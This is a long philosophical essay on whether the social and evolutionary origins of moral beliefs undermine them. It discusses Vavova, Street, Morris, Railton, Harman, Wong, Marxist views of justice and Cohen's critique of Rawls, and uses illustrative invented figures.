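White thinks that learning about an influence matters only because it indicates something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because many intelligent philosophers who know the same arguments reject his conclusion. White also considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry but thinks disagreement explains this worry too, because thoughtful students would have left Harvard believing the opposite.

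Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She regards disagreement and distorting influences as two separate kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake. In a society where everyone accepts slavery, White would have to appeal to people who might have objected, but on Vavova's account, noticing that slaveholders run the schools and punish critics could be enough to give a citizen reason for doubt.

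Her own principle is that people must revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. Whether they should become less confident, and by how much, depends on the case. She illustrates the problem with an experiment. A participant watches a short video, reads data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients, and becomes so convinced that they do that she buys her grandmother a dog. The experimenters then email her to say that half of the videos contained hidden images that primed viewers to interpret the data in a particular way, and that everyone who saw those images believed what the experimenters had intended, but they won't tell her which video she saw.

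Some invented figures show how much confidence she might lose. Suppose 200 people read about various treatments, half of which work. Hidden images convince 100 of the readers that their treatment works, whatever the data show, so 50 of them are right. Of the other 100, 45 of the 50 who read about a treatment that works are convinced, as are 5 of the 50 who read about one that doesn't. In total, 150 people are convinced and 95 of them, or 63 percent, are right. Without the images, 90 percent of convinced readers would be right. If the experimenters had shown the images to only 30 percent of the readers, about 72 percent of convinced readers would be right, so even a smaller risk should reduce her confidence somewhat.

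She can't restore it by remembering how compelling the data seemed, because they would have seemed just as compelling if the images had misled her. Any reason for or against trusting herself has to be independent of the belief and her arguments for it, and has to be more than a bare possibility. The experimenter might also have seen hidden images at some time, for example, but has no particular reason to think so.

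By this standard, Vavova thinks Cohen probably should worry, if there is a fact about the distinction that he could get wrong. He regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. Yet where students studied affected what they believed, so something other than the arguments must have influenced them. He would have had less reason to worry if he'd had separate evidence that Oxford trained better philosophers.

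Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can make more than one belief rational, as when careful jurors disagree about a hard case. On this view, Cohen and his Harvard counterparts could both be rational. But Vavova points out that people can also violate their own standards. Someone who values consistency may discover that bias or wishful thinking has led them to hold inconsistent beliefs. Consistency is useful here because a person can find such a mistake without first settling which university, or which class, is right.

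In other cases, learning about an influence causes worry but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023) calls these gray cases and argues that the person has a practical reason to do something that might relieve the worry. Cohen, for instance, could have spent a term at Harvard.

With moral beliefs, an independent reason is harder to find. The child from the estate can set aside his beliefs about voting and ask whether his parents profited from what they taught him, and whether he ever heard a labourer's side. He can treat the answers as signs of error by assuming only that people judge badly when they have a stake in the verdict and hear only one side. But he can't set aside all his moral beliefs at once, because he would then have no idea what a mistaken one looked like.

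An evolutionary version of the debunking argument raises this difficulty for everybody. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value, since people who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants. Suppose that moral truths do not depend on what anyone values. If selection had no connection with those truths, people's values could match them only by an extraordinary coincidence. Selection might instead have favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, but it is simpler to suppose that caring for children helped children survive. Street therefore concludes that moral truth does depend on what people value. She does not conclude that nobody's values are justified, and her argument gives the child from the mill town no more reason for doubt than the child from the estate.

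### Korsgaard's question to Morris

Ian Morris's book on energy and values, published in German as *Beute, Ernte, Öl* (Morris, 2020), begins with an old man he met in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982. The man was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. One of Morris's colleagues asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris attributes both the answer and his own shock at it to the ways their societies obtained energy.

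Korsgaard's reply to Morris, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (Korsgaard, 2015), distinguishes positive values, which the members of a society actually hold, from real moral values, which people ought to hold. As Stephen Macedo summarises her argument in his introduction to Morris's book, positive values can serve the function Morris assigns them only if people take them for real moral values. If people thought that their values merely supported a way of organising society that suited farming, those values would hardly serve that function any more. She therefore concluded that values could not survive if people believed Morris's theory.

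Korsgaard thinks that people can value things well or badly, and that they tend to get closer to real moral values over time. But she accepts that circumstances such as ideology, scarcity and insecurity can distort their judgment.

Morris replied that her distinction is meaningless, because the only values that exist are the ones people have held at particular times and places. In his view, people can accept this and still believe in their own values. He thinks all humans share some basic values, such as fairness, loyalty and a sense that some things are sacred, and interpret them differently as their sources of energy change. He considers conduct wrong when it violates his own fossil-fuel interpretation of these values. He condemns the Taliban for oppressing women, but says they are mainly guilty of backwardness, because the age of farming is over.

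Macedo objects that "cruel" describes the Taliban's treatment of women better than "backward". He also asks what would follow if China's one-party state turned out to be better for economic growth than liberal democracy. If moral judgment depends on what works in an age of fossil fuels, it is hard to see how Morris could call the spread of such a system a moral decline.

Morris is some evidence against Korsgaard's prediction, since he believes his theory and has kept his values. But he has had little reason to give them up, because they suit the society he lives in. The old man in Assiros would be in a more awkward position if he accepted the theory. He might still think, out of habit, that his wife should walk. But if she asked why she should carry the sack, he could tell her only that villages with such customs once did better than their rivals, which gives her no reason to carry it today.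 His belief differs in this way from a taste for sugar, which people can keep after learning why their ancestors needed it, because a taste makes no demands on anyone else.

Morris's explanation is also compatible with the existence of real moral values. A historian can explain how people came to believe that the earth is round without denying that it is. Denying that real moral values exist is a separate philosophical claim, and it removes what the debunking argument usually targets. If there are only positive values, there is no further moral truth for the old man to have missed, so the origin of his belief can't be evidence that he missed it.

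### Turning the argument on both sides

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim pointed out that the Marxist method of tracing ideas to social position also applies to Marxists. If a social origin is enough to make a moral belief unjustified, the belief that exploitation is wrong is unjustified too. If the argument applies to beliefs of every kind, historical materialism is also unjustified, and anyone who accepts the argument loses their reason for accepting it.

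Mannheim exempted mathematics and the natural sciences from the problem. In other subjects, he argued, people in each social position see some things and miss others, and educated people drawn from several classes are best placed to combine these partial views. But intellectuals have interests of their own, including an interest in believing that they understand more than other people.

Critics made similar objections to Morris. According to Pitetti, Seaford thought Morris's arguments were "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to the thought the present age needs, because Morris assumed that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Morris dismissed the charge and credited people with enough common sense to learn from experience. Korsgaard observed that Morris's scientific methods belong, by his own account, to fossil-fuel societies, yet he never doubts that they are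 better than a farming society's theology. Macedo asked why ethics can't make progress if science and history can.

Morris could reply that observation can show that scientific theories are mistaken. A geologist who is wrong about where coal lies will dig there and find none. Materialists can likewise say that the social origin of their theory of history doesn't matter as long as the evidence supports it. But they then have to drop the claim that a social origin by itself discredits a belief, and they need some comparable check on moral beliefs, including their own.

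People who defend universal principles have a similar problem. Enke found that people from societies with tight kinship put more weight on loyalty to their group, and Henrich traces Europe's loose kinship to the medieval Church's ban on marriage between cousins. Peter Singer grew up in Australia, where kinship is loose. He asks why his own group's interests should count for more than a stranger's, and that question may seem natural to him partly because of marriage rules that had nothing to do with justice to strangers.

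By Vavova's principle, Singer should ask whether he has independent reason to think loose kinship is good or bad training for moral judgment. People who deal with strangers every day may understand strangers better, while people who grow up in clans may better understand the value of loyalty. If he can't tell which matters more, he is in much the same position as Cohen and should be somewhat less confident in impartial concern as a starting point.

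Logical consistency is less vulnerable. Contradictory judgments can't all be true, and that is a reason to avoid contradictions whatever a person's upbringing.

### How social conflict might correct moral beliefs

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes something that could count against a mistaken moral belief, as the empty mine counts against a mistaken geological one. He defines what is morally right as what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He calls this rationality from a social point of view. By interests he means what is actually good for people, which may differ from what they currently want.

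A builder may explain that a roof collapsed under snow because its rafters were thinner than they ought to have been. This "ought" refers to facts about timber and the weight of snow, and roofs that fall short of the standard tend to collapse whatever their builders believe. Railton thinks something similar happens, though much less reliably, to societies that neglect some people's interests.

Suppose a society gives little weight to the interests of its tenant farmers. Everyone, including the tenants, may consider this just. The tenants may still lose morale and stop respecting authority, and this discontent can help explain why they later come to believe they are suffering an injustice. Isolation or repression may keep them from protesting, while a weakened government or new resources may give them an opportunity. If they and their allies do protest, they press for rules that take more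 account of their interests, which moves the rules closer to what is rational from a social point of view. They need not intend this. Railton notes that such groups often want only to recover customary rights, as the rebels did in Thompson's history of the Black Act.

On this account, a moral belief can have a material cause and also be true, because the cause tends to push beliefs towards the truth. Premise 2 of the debunking argument is then wrong about some social causes and right about others. To tell them apart, Railton suggests that people have grounds to question a moral intuition, however firmly they hold it, if pressures like the tenants' protest played no significant part in producing it.

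This test distinguishes between the two children's beliefs. The child in the mill town learned to believe in equal political rights from trade unionists, who were demanding more weight for workers' interests, while the child on the estate learned from people who already had power that only property owners should vote. The test also casts doubt on the beliefs of Morris's farmers, because a custom can help a village outcompete its neighbours while leaving its women worse off. According to Macedo, Seaford asked why Morris did not take peasants' occasional grumbling as a sign that they still believed in equality but had no power to act on it. On Railton's view, the grumbling could be evidence that something was wrong with the hierarchy.

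Railton does not expect steady progress. Plantation slavery in the Americas appeared late in history and lasted for centuries. He would predict at most an uneven trend, over a very long time, in favour of groups that can organise. Children and future generations can't organise, so they depend on other people to identify with them.

Railton does predict that some norms will improve sooner than others. Almost anyone can steal or be stolen from, so nearly everyone benefits from a rule against theft. The same is true of rules against violence and broken promises. Slavery, caste and the subordination of women should last longer, because one side has much more power to harm the other. Railton thinks history broadly fits this pattern. Engels also expected every society with movable property to forbid theft, but Railton's theory explains why societies agreed that theft was wrong so much earlier than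 they agreed that slavery was.

Railton calls his own historical accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded", and better ones might not settle the matter. Groups win concessions when they can cause trouble, and the groups that can cause the most trouble are not always the ones whose interests have received too little weight. When Parliament ended slavery, for example, it compensated only the owners. Railton accepts that some pressures move norms in the wrong direction, but he relies on his own definition of rightness to decide which direction is wrong. A landowner who thinks that property owners' interests should count for more could accept every historical claim Railton makes and still think the concessions were wrong.

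Railton acknowledges that his argument presupposes the moral theory it defends. When he reports that moral concern has widened from the tribe to the whole species, he relies on academic ethics and public argument in the societies with the most developed science. People who doubt those societies' moral standards will not accept that as evidence of progress. The argument is still useful to someone who already thinks everyone's interests count equally, because it shows that a materialist history of that belief need not undermine it.

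Railton also gives up the idea that morality gives everyone a reason to act. David Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it suits him. On Railton's view, the knave can agree that his conduct is unjust and ask what that has to do with him. Railton takes a similar view of consistency. A man who has confused his memories of two old acquaintances may hold contradictory beliefs about them, and it may not be worth his time to find the mistake. One of those beliefs is still false, just as the knave's conduct is still wrong even if he has no reason to change it.

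## Whether social origins make morality relative

Railton thinks one standard of rightness applies to everybody, so he thinks the landowner is mistaken. A metaethical relativist would say that the landowner's judgment may be true relative to his own standpoint and false relative to his tenants'. Evidence that moral beliefs vary with class, kinship or crops does not establish relativism, though it makes the view tempting.

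### From different beliefs to relative truth

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers' bodies, as a people called the Callatiae did. They said nothing could make them do it. He then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were horrified. Herodotus concluded that custom is lord of all.

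Both peoples may have believed that sons should honour their dead fathers and disagreed only about how. Even if their basic values differed, that would not show that moral truth is relative. People also disagree about how human beings came to exist, but there is still a fact about how they did.

Someone can infer metaethical relativism from moral differences between societies only by adding two premises. The first is that if one morality were true for everyone, societies would have converged on it by now. The second is that some moral judgments are nevertheless true. Without the second premise, the differences might just as well show that every moral judgment is false, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie believed.

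Evidence about social causes makes the first premise harder to defend. If planters believe in slavery because they profit from it, they will keep disagreeing with abolitionists even if slavery is wrong for everyone. A relativist must therefore point to disagreements that ignorance and self-interest don't explain, or give an argument that doesn't start from disagreement.

### Morality as a bargain

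In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of a 1975 article, Gilbert Harman bases his case for relativism on what moral judgments mean. A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. Harman thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether it is simply wrong of someone to do something. It is wrong relative to an agreement, which can be unspoken and exists when each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983), he borrows David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who adjust to each other until they row at the same rate, usually between the rates they would each prefer.

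Harman applies this only to what he calls inner judgments, such as "he ought not to have done that" or "it was wrong of him". He thinks these judgments imply that the person had a reason to act differently, and he thinks people's reasons come from their own goals and intentions. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager, and moral arguments against it would only amuse him. Harman considers it a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to do it. People can still call him a criminal, or call Hitler evil, because those are not inner judgments.

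The philosopher Loren Lomasky thinks Harman mistakes a pointless remark for a misuse of language. In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky agrees that there is little point in telling the gangster that he ought not to kill, but argues that it makes sense to say so to a third person, such as a strict believer in keeping promises who wonders whether the gangster should honour his contract. Harman also assumes, without argument, that Kant was wrong to think reason alone can move people to act.

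His main evidence for such an agreement is a puzzle about harm and help. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others who need organs. They believe the doctor has a duty to help patients but a stronger duty not to harm them. This would be odd if morality came from sympathy, which should favour the five.

Harman uses unequal bargaining power to explain why the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. Rich and poor, strong and weak all benefit if people refrain from harming each other. But the rich and strong would provide most of the help under a strong duty to help and receive little in return, so they accept only a weak one.

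Lomasky objects that the rich would have no reason to accept even a weak duty. He also cites Christopher New, who pointed out that a poor but strong man has little to gain from a ban on harm, because he has nothing to fear from a rich weakling and could rob him. To show how much these objections matter, the table gives invented figures for what three people would gain or lose from each rule.

| Rule | Rich and weak | Poor and weak | Poor and strong |
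|---|---|---|---|
| Do not harm others | +9 | +4 | −2 |
| Weak duty to help | −3 | +4 | +4 |
| Strong duty to help | −15 | +12 | +12 |

If the three vote on one rule at a time, both objections succeed, and no rule gets everyone's consent. But they can also bargain over the rules as a package. A ban on harm combined with a weak duty to help leaves them with gains of 6, 8 and 2. Combining the ban with a strong duty would leave the rich man 6 worse off. The arrangement Harman describes is therefore the only one that benefits all three. But if the strong man lost 5 from the ban instead of 2, no arrangement would benefit all three. Lomasky is right that the idea of a bargain does not by itself determine the outcome. He adds that the poor are usually more numerous, which is also a kind of strength.

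The doctor's case is also a problem for Harman's view. Lomasky points out that rich and poor are about equally likely to suffer from failing organs. Someone who doesn't know whose organs will fail is five times as likely to be saved as to be cut up, so self-interested bargainers might well allow the operation. Harman could answer with an argument he takes from Thomas Hobbes: people know that they would try to save their own lives, so they can't sincerely intend not to. This would explain why nobody would agree to lie still for the surgeon, but not why they couldn't all agree to let surgeons sedate people first.

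Lomasky prefers to explain the puzzle by natural rights of the kind John Locke defended, since harming someone interferes with their living their own life, while failing to help them does not. Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, replied that only relativism could provide a plausible foundation for such rights. Lomasky answered that rights people have simply because they are human cannot depend on an agreement. He admits he has not shown that people have these rights, so his explanation is no better established than Harman's.

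### Agreements on bad terms

If Harman is right about the origin of these duties, people who got a poor bargain may wonder why they should respect it. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, argues that anyone who learned that the duty to help is weak only because the rich would not agree to a stronger one would tend to stop seeing it as less urgent than the duty not to harm. Harman replied that this debunking argument assumes relativism is false, and Lomasky agreed. But Harman had recommended relativism because it explains people's moral intuitions, so in Lomasky's view Harman can't set aside an intuition just because it conflicts with relativism.

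A related objection is that agreements do not bind people who made them under duress or from an unfairly weak position, which suggests that some moral principles come before any agreement. Harman replies that the objection confuses explicit agreements with tacit ones. A forced signature does not bind, but that principle is itself part of what people in our society have tacitly agreed to. If the same society has pushed its poorest members into accepting terms they would otherwise have refused, its morality is incoherent, and its members can criticise it by their own standards.

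Harman imagines two societies where slavery is hereditary and everyone accepts it, including the slaves. In the first, other shared principles condemn slavery, and only a myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. Once people see through the myth, the principles they already share imply that owners ought to free their slaves. In the second society, no shared principle counts against slavery. Outsiders may still call that society unjust, but he thinks it would be out of place to say that keeping slaves was wrong of the owners.

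Under Harman's definition, some slaves have no duty to obey. Because an agreement consists of people's present intentions, a slave who obeys only for fear of the whip is not a party to it. But then his owner owes him nothing under it either, unless the owners have agreed among themselves to protect outsiders. The slave would probably say that this misses his complaint, which is about what his owner is doing to him and would be just as strong if nobody had ever agreed to anything.

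Harman doubts that the second society is likely to exist, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. He thinks people feel constant pressure to make their attitudes coherent, and that this pressure largely explains why attitudes to foreigners and infanticide have changed. This partly answers Lomasky's question of why bargainers would protect infants, who cannot bargain. But Harman also thinks habit and self-interest can outweigh coherence. Slaves can threaten to revolt, which gives their owners another reason to offer new terms. Harman describes people's concern for animals, which can't make such threats, as weak and wavering. In Harman's theory, as in Railton's, groups that can cause trouble are likely to get better terms.

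### Several true moralities

David Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues from the most difficult cases of moral disagreement. He thinks the best explanation of these cases includes the claim that no single morality is the true or most justified one. He mainly compares traditions that prize relationships and community with traditions that prize personal autonomy and rights. He begins with his own childhood in the Midwest, where family duties weighed much more heavily on him, as a son in a Chinese American family, than on his European American friends.

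According to Wong, moralities develop to promote and regulate cooperation and to help each person order conflicting motives. Human nature limits which codes can do both. A code that told people to break their promises whenever they would benefit would fail to promote cooperation. But a code that expects a daughter to put her parents before her career might succeed, and so might one that leaves the choice to her. Wong concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities.

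A universalist can accept much of this. If both codes for daughters are acceptable, it may be true for everyone that families are permitted to live by either. Wong's limits also apply to every society, whatever its members believe. He therefore has to show that the moralities within the limits really conflict, and that neither side has made a mistake. It is also unclear how strict the limits are. A caste system might keep the peace for centuries and give its members a settled idea of their place. If Wong rules it out because it is unfair to the lowest caste, his limits depend on fairness as well as cooperation.

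The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticises the way relativists describe cultures. An anthropologist who reports that a society believes in filial obedience has to judge whose opinions count as the society's and pass over the members who disagree. The same problem arose in 1947, when the American Anthropological Association issued a statement on human rights in its members' name and many of them rejected it.

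Wong himself gives a good example of disagreement within a tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. An investigator who asked both of them what Confucians believe about family loyalty would get different answers.

Moody-Adams's criticism is most damaging to the view that an act is right if the agent's culture approves of it. When members of a culture disagree, it may have no single verdict. If the majority's verdict counts, a reformer is wrong by definition until most people agree with her. The criticism also casts doubt on Harman's imagined societies, where even the slaves accept slavery. It does less damage to Wong's main argument, because a disagreement between two Confucians may be as hard to resolve as one between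 a Confucian and a liberal.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether some rules are common to all societies. They regard morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Using game theory, they identified seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would consider them good. They then searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent all regions of the world and to limit the influence of neighbours on each other. The search found 3,460 relevant paragraphs, and coders recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

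| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that it is good | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% |

Of the 962 moral judgments the coders recorded, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one report describes stealing openly as admirable because it shows the thief is not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs show that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property. The low figure for dividing resources is partly due to the method, since the coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute and left out general praise of sharing. More generally, a missing rule may only mean that no anthropologist wrote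 about it.

The figure of 961 out of 962 probably overstates the agreement. The instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, so some of the approval may have come from the anthropologists' choice of words. Curry and colleagues also explain the exception in Chuuk as one cooperative value outweighing another. If they can explain every exception this way, it is hard to see what would refute their theory.

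In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to 256 societies by using a computer to analyze the reports. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. A computer can cover far more text than human coders, but it may be worse at detecting whether people approve of what the text describes.

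These results count against the strongest form of descriptive relativism, which denies that societies share any values. But they leave room for disagreement about how to apply the shared rules. Almost every society respected property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholder and an abolitionist may therefore both say that stealing is wrong. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer. Both valued fairness, but their positions affected what they thought it required.

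Societies may also rank the same values differently. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and Curry and colleagues did not measure how each society ranked them. They had the impression that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. Wong, who also commented on the study, thinks this kind of variety favours his pluralism over both extreme relativism and strict universalism.

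Neither agreement nor disagreement about general rules can show whether the rules are universally valid. If Curry and colleagues had found approval of slavery in all 60 societies, few readers would have concluded that slavery is right. Harman could also accept their findings. People everywhere have to raise children, share food and avoid fights, so they may reach similar agreements, but each agreement could still apply only to the people who joined it.

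### Justice and the mode of production

Marx and Engels expected moral codes to vary with the way a society produces what it needs. Charles Mills notes in *Marxism, ‘Ideology,’ and Moral Objectivism* (1994) that for most of the twentieth century, commentators assumed Marxism was hard to reconcile with objective morality. Some classed Marx as a relativist, and others thought he believed that all moral judgments are false.

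Marx gave some reason to think that social origins make morality relative. In a passage that Li Yitian quotes in *Moral Pluralism*, he asks whether capitalist distribution is not "the only 'fair' distribution on the basis of the present-day mode of production". The philosopher Allen Wood took such remarks literally in "The Marxian Critique of Justice" (1972). On his reading, Marx thought that a transaction is just if it fits its mode of production and unjust if it conflicts with it.

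Suppose a spinner's daily wage buys goods that took six hours to make, and she works ten hours for it. Marx held that the mill owner has paid the full value of what he bought, which is her capacity to work for a day. His profit comes from the remaining four hours. Wood concluded that for Marx this exchange is not unjust, because capitalist production consists of exchanges like it. He thought Marx condemned capitalism for other reasons, such as the servitude it imposes on workers.

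This makes justice depend on the mode of production of the society being judged, not on the standpoint of the person judging, so it isn't metaethical relativism. If slavery fitted the ancient economy, then on Wood's reading it was just, and anyone who calls it unjust is mistaken, whether a modern critic or an ancient slave.

Norman Geras replied in "The Controversy about Marx and Justice" that Marx also calls the mill owner's profit robbery. Nobody can rob the spinner of something she has no right to, so the word implies that the profit is unjust. Geras added that the exchange looks equal only if one ignores where the owner's money comes from. If the owner pays this week's wages out of what the spinner produced last week without pay, he is buying her work with her own product. Geras concluded that Marx thought capitalism was unjust but did not realise it. This reading fits both sets of passages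 better than Wood's, although it means that Marx misunderstood his own view.

Marx's theory of history does not imply relativism, whatever Marx believed. William Shaw, in *Marxism and Moral Objectivity* (1981), calls historical materialism a sociological theory of morality but denies that it commits anyone to metaethical relativism. A Marxist needs the same additional premises as anyone else to arrive at relativism.

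Kai Nielsen reached a similar conclusion in *Marxism and the Moral Point of View* (1989). He distinguished relativism from the view that what is right depends on circumstances. For example, villagers whose next harvest could fail may have a duty to share grain that villagers with full shops nearby do not have, whatever either group believes. Nielsen also denied that historical materialism confines people to the ideas of their own society. If it did, Marx and Engels could hardly have criticised capitalism.

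The charge that morality is ideology doesn't imply relativism either. Mills quotes Ziyad Husami's reply to Wood, which distinguishes a morality from beliefs about it. Members of a class who claim that their moral outlook has nothing to do with history or their interests hold a false belief about their morality, but the morality itself may still be correct. For example, a manufacturer could be right to oppose slavery even if he is mistaken about why he opposes it.

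Engels wrote in *Anti-Dühring* that there had on the whole been progress in morality, as in every other branch of human knowledge. To call one morality an advance on another, he needed a standard that applied to both. He offered durability, claiming that proletarian morality contained the most elements likely to last because it represented the future. But a morality could last because its supporters won, even if it was no better than the one it replaced.

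Li defends a similar standard. He argues that socialist morality is better than capitalist morality because it belongs to a more progressive mode of production. Sean Sayers, in *Marx (Key Ethical Thinkers)*, reports an objection from Geras. If "progressive" only means "later", it gives no reason to prefer socialism, and if it means "better", someone still has to explain why socialism is better.

Sayers answers by comparing communists to doctors. Doctors study facts about the body and are also committed to health. Their goal is not arbitrary, because the body itself tends towards health. In the same way, he thinks, communists adopt a goal towards which history is already moving. But bodies also tend to age and die, and doctors do not aim at death. They support the tendencies that are good for the patient, so they first need some idea of what is good for people.

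Sayers does find such an idea in Marx, who criticised capitalism for turning work into hated toil and preventing people from developing their abilities. In *Marx's Ethical Vision* (2024), the philosopher Vanessa Wills argues that this kind of ethical outlook runs through Marx's work, early and late. It lets a Marxist compare societies without relying on what their members believe. An ancient slave whose owner controlled all his work had little chance to develop his abilities, even if slavery suited the ancient economy and everyone he knew thought it just. History can show which societies have allowed more people to develop their abilities, but this argument, like Railton's, depends on the assumption that everyone counts equally.

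## Principles, facts and ideal theory

History alone cannot show that everyone counts equally. G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, came to believe that no fact of any kind could be the ultimate support for a moral principle. He mainly criticized John Rawls, whose principles of justice rest partly on general facts about people and societies. Other critics objected instead that Rawls ignored too many facts, especially facts about oppression.

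### Rawls's compliant society

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. In this imaginary situation, which he calls the original position, people know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Someone who might turn out to be a labourer has no reason to reserve the vote for landowners. Rawls concludes that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities of income and wealth only if these benefit the worst-off, a condition he calls the difference principle.

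The invented figures below give the average income of three equally large groups under three economic systems.

| System | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra pay for scarce skills, high taxes | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| Extra pay for scarce skills, low taxes | 8 | 30 | 70 |

The difference principle selects the second system, although average income is 36 in the third and about 21 in the second. This result depends on the fact that skilled people produce more when they earn more. If they worked just as hard for equal pay, everyone could have about 21, and the principle would select equality.

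Rawls begins with what he calls ideal theory, in which he works out principles for a society where nearly everyone accepts and follows them. He also assumes favourable conditions, which Van Wulven (2018), in *A Marxian Critique of Nonideal Theory*, explains as enough resources and development to sustain a constitutional democracy. Non-ideal theory comes afterwards and covers responses to injustice, including civil disobedience, punishment and the transition to a just society. Rawls thought non-ideal theory would have no aim until philosophers had at least outlined the ideal.

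Van Wulven uses a bar bill to show what ideal theory leaves open. Suppose five friends agree to each pay for their own drinks, and each owes £12. If two of them leave without paying, the agreement does not settle whether the other three must pay an extra £8 each to cover the bill.

Rawls took another condition from David Hume, who argued that people need rules of justice only because their generosity is limited and nature does not supply everything they want. If goods were unlimited, or if everyone cared as much about strangers as about themselves, nobody would need rules about property. Hume thought the rules also stop applying in extreme scarcity, as when survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever will keep them alive. Rawls calls the conditions between these extremes the circumstances of justice.

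On this account, as on Engels's account of the commandment against theft, justice is an answer to a problem that arises only under certain material conditions. But the conditions do not determine the answer, since goods were moderately scarce and generosity was limited in Jamaica both before and after emancipation.

### Cohen's chain of principles

Cohen set out his argument in "Facts and Principles" (2003). By a principle he means a general directive about what people ought to do. By a fact he means any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, lists three premises, which in plainer words are:

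1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes or implies a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on holding after they stopped believing the fact.
3. This chain of explanations does not go on for ever.

Anyone who holds a principle because of a fact is therefore also committed to a principle that rests on no fact. Cohen calls this a fact-insensitive principle.

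His own example, which Ronzoni and Valentini work through in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, is about promises. A woman believes that people should keep their promises, because only then can others safely pursue their projects. That fact matters to her because she believes we ought to help people pursue their projects. If she learned that people could manage just as well without relying on promises, she might give up the principle about promises but would still believe in helping people with their projects.

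That second principle may rest on another fact, such as the fact that people can be happy only if they pursue projects of their own. If so, she must also think that we ought to promote people's happiness. This last principle may not rest on any fact, but if it does, she will need a further principle to explain why that fact supports it. Cohen thinks the chain has to end because few people would accept that she has infinitely many principles to appeal to. Someone who could never finish the chain would also not know why she held her principles.

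A fact-insensitive principle can still mention facts. "Relieve the pain of anyone who is in pain" could hold in a world where nobody was in pain. Some philosophers therefore suspect that Cohen's conclusion is trivial, since the woman could make any principle fact-insensitive by adding a condition, such as "if promises help people pursue their projects, keep them". Kofman (2012) raises an objection of this kind in *How Insensitive*. But such a conditional only restates the connection between the fact and the principle, and Cohen wants to know why the connection holds. Bertram expects the principles at the end of the chain to have real content, for example that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern.

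Fact-insensitive principles need not be correct or universally valid, however. Cohen's argument applies to anyone who understands their own principles, including people whose principles are mistaken. The man who grew up on a landed estate may say that only property owners should vote because labourers can move away if the town is badly run. If he is asked why that matters, he may answer that people should have a say only over what they can't escape. That principle could rest on no fact, just like the mill-town child's belief that everyone's interests count equally.

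In *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, Mandle (2009) describes Cohen's complaint that Rawls confused the first principles of justice with "rules of regulation", which a society adopts for their effects, in light of the facts and sometimes for the sake of values other than justice. In the table, extra pay for scarce skills helps the worst-off only because skilled people would do less without it. Cohen accepted that a society might be wise to pay them more, but denied that this made the inequality just.

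He compared their position to that of a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return this child without a ransom, and that the parents should therefore pay. The parents may find this convincing, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify himself, because he himself makes the second premise true.

Ronzoni and Valentini defend Rawls by arguing that the chain could end in a rule about how to construct theories. Constructivists like Rawls hold that principles are valid because a suitable procedure selects them. If someone asks why people should trust the procedure, a constructivist can say that theorists should not assume more than anyone can plausibly claim to know. That rule rests on no fact, but it is not a principle about how people should treat each other.

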